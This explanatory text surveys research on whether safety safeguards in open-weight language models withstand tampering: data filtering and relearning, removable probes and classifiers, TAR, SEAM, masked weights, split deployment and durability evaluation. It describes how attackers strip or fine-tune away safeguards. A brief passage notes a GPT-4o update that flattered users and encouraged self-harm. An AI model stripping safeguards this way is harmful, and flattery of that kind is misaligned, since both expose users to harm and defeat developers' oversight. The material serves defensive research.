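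In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi found that a model could relearn filtered knowledge with much less fine-tuning. They removed medical documents from a collection of educational web pages, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the rest, and fine-tuned it on biomedical papers from PubMed. After 100,000 tokens, it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering out individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents raised the number of tokens needed to 230,000. Filtering documents and also pushing the model away from medical text during pretraining raised it to 2.09 million.

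These amounts of training differ from Shilov and colleagues' by a factor of several hundred, and different definitions of recovery probably explain much of the gap. Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia biology, which their unfiltered model had studied at length. Glarou and Jaggi tested on research papers, which are probably rare among educational web pages, so their unfiltered model was easier to match. A fine-tuned model might match it largely by picking up the style of a medical paper. Neither number measures how much training would restore a dangerous skill.

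The advantage over unlearning also depends on how the developer filters. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after token filtering as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on bigger models. The largest filtered models had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match the medical knowledge of the token-filtered one with about 1/7,000 as much computation, and that of the document-filtered one with about 1/30 as much.

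There is also a theoretical objection. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and that the advantage measured for the *Deep Ignorance* models depends on how their weights are represented.

Deletion and filtering therefore raise the cost of misuse from cents to perhaps tens of dollars, and they also require an attacker to find the right data. Finding it may be the larger obstacle. Medical papers are easy to download, but a good collection of text on a rare and dangerous technique may be hard to get.

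### Knowledge, judgement and tools

Deletion works best when a developer can identify the text that teaches a capability and do without most of it. But much harmful behaviour draws on knowledge that the model also needs for ordinary work. The pharmacy's assistant needs information about what a valid prescription looks like, and the same information would help someone forge one, so the model has to judge what the person wants. Honesty is similar, because a model uses the same facts to tell the truth and to lie.

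Even subjects with their own literature overlap with others. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. A developer can therefore leave the capability in place by removing too little, or make the model useless for biology by removing too much.

Behaviour can sometimes be separated in a simple setting. In another of their experiments, an agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted it to reach the diamond, but usually could not see which one it had reached. They used the few cases they could see to train one expert for each goal, then relied on the diamond expert alone. When they could see 5% of the squares, this worked about as well as ordinary methods did with 30%. The researchers warn that the approach requires the remaining part to behave coherently by itself,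 which it may not do when the behaviour is more complex.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject it lacks knowledge of. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why filtered models were worse at distinguishing two medical fields, neurology and infectious disease. They could recognise a forbidden subject but had trouble making distinctions within it, and judging a particular request often requires such distinctions.

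A model can also regain access to dangerous knowledge without any change to its weights. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of their method. In *Deep Ignorance*, adding a defence that scrambles the model's hidden states for harmful text helped prevent this, but no defence tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information. A company that hosts the model can use a guard model to screen search results and documents before the main model reads them, but users who run downloaded weights can skip that screening.

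## When someone who controls the weights wants safety gone

Overwriting, input drift and bypass matter only while a safety component is running. Whoever holds the weights decides whether it runs. The pharmacy chain would probably keep its safety head switched on, but someone who wants harmful answers can run the model without it, no matter how well the head would have survived fine-tuning.

### Leaving the component out

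Zhang and colleagues' header probe doesn't change the model's weights, so a copy of Gemma 2 9B without the probe is the original Gemma. When the researchers started the model 500 tokens into a harmful answer without the probe, it refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of harmful requests, compared with close to 100% with the probe.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as valuable to release alongside an open model but trivial for its users to disable. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI and its research partners released in August 2022 together with a safety checker. The checker was a separate classifier that compared each finished picture with a list of mostly sexual concepts and replaced any match with a black image. The generator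 worked without the checker, and many people ran it that way. For the next major version, released that November, the developers filtered adult images out of the training data, which changes the weights themselves. Retraining can reverse that too. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

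Control of the weights also determines who can repair a safeguard. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download millions of times a month. Likewise, people can refit a head after fine-tuning only if they still control the model and want the head to work.

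### Training the whole network to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training takes the opposite approach. It adds no part that a user could leave out, and tries to arrange all the weights so that harmful fine-tuning makes little progress. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method TAR. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeats three steps:

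1. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and compute the gradient of this safety loss at the copy's weights.
3. Use that gradient to update the original model, together with a second gradient that preserves its general ability. This is one step of the outer loop.

The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

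λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) is the model after simulated fine-tuning, E averages over different simulated attacks, and L_TR is the safety loss. L_retain is the usual next-token loss on ordinary text plus a penalty for moving the hidden states away from their original values. The two λs set the balance between the two losses. Step 3 is an approximation, because an exact gradient would have to include the original weights' effect on every step of the attack.

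A model with two weights shows what the inner loop adds. Suppose its harmful skill is a·x, with a = 1 and x = 0, and an attacker trains x towards a skill of 1 using the loss ½(1 − ax)² and a learning rate of 0.5. Ordinary safety training would not change a, because the skill is zero whatever a is. But one step of the simulated attack raises x to 0.5, and in that copy reducing a would lower the skill, so the outer loop reduces a. If a falls to 0.1 while x stays at zero, the model's harmful skill is still zero, but the attacker now needs 460 steps instead of four to raise it to 0.9. The attack still succeeds eventually, and if harmless skills also depend on a, reducing it weakens them too, which is why the objective needs its second term.

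The choice of safety loss made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's training loss, they disrupted only the first few steps of the simulated attack. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually worked throughout the attack. For refusals, they used the DPO loss.

They tested dangerous knowledge in Llama 3 8B with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, by default 500 steps long. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last two columns cover general knowledge outside the restricted subject:

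| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

By these averages, TAR resisted retraining far better than RMU but lost about 11 points of general knowledge. It protected refusals much less well. After five kinds of harmful fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average (the paper's text says 61.7%), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, a large loss for a drop of about nine points in jailbreak success. But the refusal version had only 100 outer training steps, compared with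 750 for the knowledge version, and its training objective gave resistance much less weight, so the gap doesn't prove that refusals are inherently harder to protect.

### Making harmful training damage the model

Another approach lets the attacker retrain the model but tries to make the result useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method called SEAM, which minimises

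L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_a, g_b)

The vector g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. Their cosine is −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the last term makes learning from harmful data undo ordinary skills. For example, suppose g_a has length 2, g_b has length 1, and their cosine is −0.8. A training step on harmful data with a learning rate of 0.1 then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.16. L_unlearn makes the model worse at harmful answers before the attack starts, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to ordinary skills. L_refuse trains the model to refuse the same requests.

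SEAM barely affected Llama 2 7B before any attack. The model's average score on four ability tests went from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. In attacks using 1,000 harmful examples at several intensities, SEAM kept harmfulness lower than any rival method did. Under the most intense attack, the model's ability score fell below 30%, close to guessing on some tests.

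The researchers counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its ability score stayed above 30%, and reported that no attack in their main tests achieved this. In a separate test, which used harmful data from categories that SEAM had not trained on, one of five attacks narrowly succeeded, leaving harmfulness at 11.7% and ability at 49.7%. The unprotected model's harmfulness reached 27.1% under the same attack.

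SEAM may be more useful against accidents. When harmful examples made up 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset, the unprotected model's harmfulness rose to 76.6% and SEAM's to 9.5%, with no loss of ability. A company that overlooked some harmful examples in its data would therefore still have a working model. SEAM also held up after fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless prompts that sounded sensitive. It refused 98% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the unprotected model. The opposing gradients could explain this, because they should cause training on harmless data to make the model worse at harmful answers. The difference is small and comes from one dataset, but it suggests that diffuse safety can also become more durable without a separate component. The researchers did not test very large models, and they left further attacks designed around the mechanism to future work.

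### Hiding which weights did the learning

TAR and SEAM both need examples of the harm they are meant to prevent. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a method that needs no such examples, because it tries to make all unauthorised fine-tuning less effective. Early in pretraining, the developer selects the 70% of weights with the largest gradients. Training updates only these weights, while the other 30% keep their random starting values but still take part in every prediction. The developer then publishes all the weights but keeps the mask, a list of the trained weights, private.

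A user without the mask will normally update both groups. The researchers argue that this disrupts the model, because the loss is fairly flat in the directions that pretraining has optimised but rises steeply in the others. Their proposition is that a sufficiently small fine-tuning step of size η raises the expected pretraining loss by at least cη², for some positive constant c.

The published proof does not establish this. The untrained weights are not at a minimum, so the change in loss also contains a term proportional to η, which could have either sign according to the proof sketch. For small η, this term outweighs the η² term. If a user continued pretraining on the same data with every weight free to change, a small enough step would normally lower the loss.

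The experiments do show that fine-tuning worked less well on the masked model. The researchers pretrained a 1.1-billion-parameter model with and without the mask and fine-tuned both on nine language-understanding tests. Full fine-tuning raised the ordinary model's average score from 38.4% to 68.6% and the masked model's from 42.2% to 59.6%. The masked model gained a little over half as much, which is still too much to call it "non-fine-tunable". Users who had the mask generally got better results than those who didn't.

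The models were also very weak. The reported settings imply only about 164 million tokens of pretraining, and before fine-tuning both versions scored around 50% on several two-choice tests, about what guessing would give. This makes it hard to tell whether the method would preserve the abilities of a useful model. The researchers did not test harmful data or refusals either. Slower learning may not protect refusals, since a few updates can destroy them, but it would hinder the pharmacy chain unless the developer gave the chain the mask.

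### What independent tests taught about evaluation

Later independent evaluations, including *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and the TamperBench study by Hossain and colleagues, overcame many of the published defences. Their main lesson is that a defence is easy to overrate, even when its developers test it honestly.

Qi and colleagues repeated published tests with five random seeds. The original results usually fell within the range they found but did not represent the worst case. An attacker can try repeatedly and keep the best run. If an attack works one time in five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, but ten independent attempts will succeed at least once 89% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report every seed and highlight the worst result.

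Averages across different attacks can mislead in the same way. The published evaluation of TAR's biosecurity version came to include 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings. If 26 attacks left a model at 27% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the average would be below 30%, close to what guessing would score, even though an attacker would need only one of those two. Testing many settings helps only if the report also shows which settings worked best for the attacker.

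A claim of durability should also specify how much tampering the model can withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings given to safes, where TL-15 means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The equivalent for a language model would specify the permitted kinds of tampering, the amount of data and the number of training steps. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. They also note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so limits on money and time are more informative than a step count.

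Some defences help against limited attacks. Hossain and colleagues restricted one attack to 64 training steps on data that was 2% harmful, which is closer to an accident than a determined attack. A defence called Booster, tuned for this case, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the pretrained version of Llama 3 8B, it cut harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under a full-strength attack, neither Booster nor the other defence they tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82.

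Evaluators have to test general ability before the attack as well as after it. The published TAR version of Llama 3 8B scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the original model scored about 45%. About 8 points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Two other defences reduced Llama models to between 7% and 9%. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so its resistance has little practical value.

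Testing only the released model also cannot show how quickly it would relearn a removed skill. Rosati and colleagues constructed an example of a model that contains no information about the removed skill, by either of two mathematical measures, yet recovers it in a single training step. Certifying resistance therefore requires both a check on what the model knows at release and some limit on how fast an attacker can restore the skill.

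Fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to it is not a sufficient standard, because people who run their own copy of a model may be able to change its behaviour without training it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to assess the range of variants that others could make from a release, and concludes that current safeguards typically fail across that range. Few developers seem to make this assessment. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

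### A visible component or a diffuse one

The clear boundary that lets a provider test and repair a separate component also makes the component easier to remove. Removing it requires no data and leaves all of the underlying model's abilities intact.

Diffuse safety has no such boundary, so removing it takes some training or editing, which can harm other skills. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmfulness without limiting the loss of ability, Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. But for every model, they also found highly harmful versions that stayed within 10% of the original score, so a careful attacker can avoid most of this damage. The pharmacy chain can still erode the same training by accident.

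A developer who publishes weights has good reason to use both a separate safety component and diffuse safety training. The component helps cooperative users, who will keep it running, and diffuse training determines how the model behaves for everyone else. If a developer relied on a classifier head and skipped refusal training, anyone who left out the head would have a model that had never been trained to refuse. Even several layers of defence may leave gaps. In experiments for their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) rarely stopped attacks from another stage.

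### Tying safety to something the user needs

A developer could discourage removal of the safety component by binding it to a useful function. If a safety expert also held medical knowledge, for example, deleting it would make the model worse at medicine. SEAM is the closest tested case, but it ties useful skills to what happens during harmful training and doesn't address deletion. The binding would also have to be hard to undo, since Wei and colleagues removed a safety-specific part of Llama 2 with little loss of other skills. Binding would make repair harder too, because replacing a faulty safety expert would also affect the model's medical answers.

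Alternatively, the provider could keep part of the system on its own servers. That part would have to include something the model needs to answer, such as several of its layers. The user's computer would run the other layers and exchange hidden states with the server. The server could check those states and stop an answer. Keeping only a classifier head on the server would not be enough, because a user with the complete model could generate answers without contacting it.

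Casper and colleagues call this split deployment and describe two main obstacles. The first is that attackers could steal the missing layers by reconstructing them. This is easy when both the model and its private portion are small, but researchers do not yet know how the effort required grows with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden. The second is delay, because the two computers must communicate for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take 25 seconds longer. Most research on split models aims to run large models on small devices or to keep users' data private, so there is little evidence about how well splitting a model protects a safeguard.

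Two other ways to keep control are even less developed. Hardware locking would tie a model to secure chips that many users don't have. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, so far works only for models with tens of millions of parameters. None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues see them mainly as intermediate stages that let a developer watch how people use a model and improve its safeguards before deciding whether to publish all the weights.
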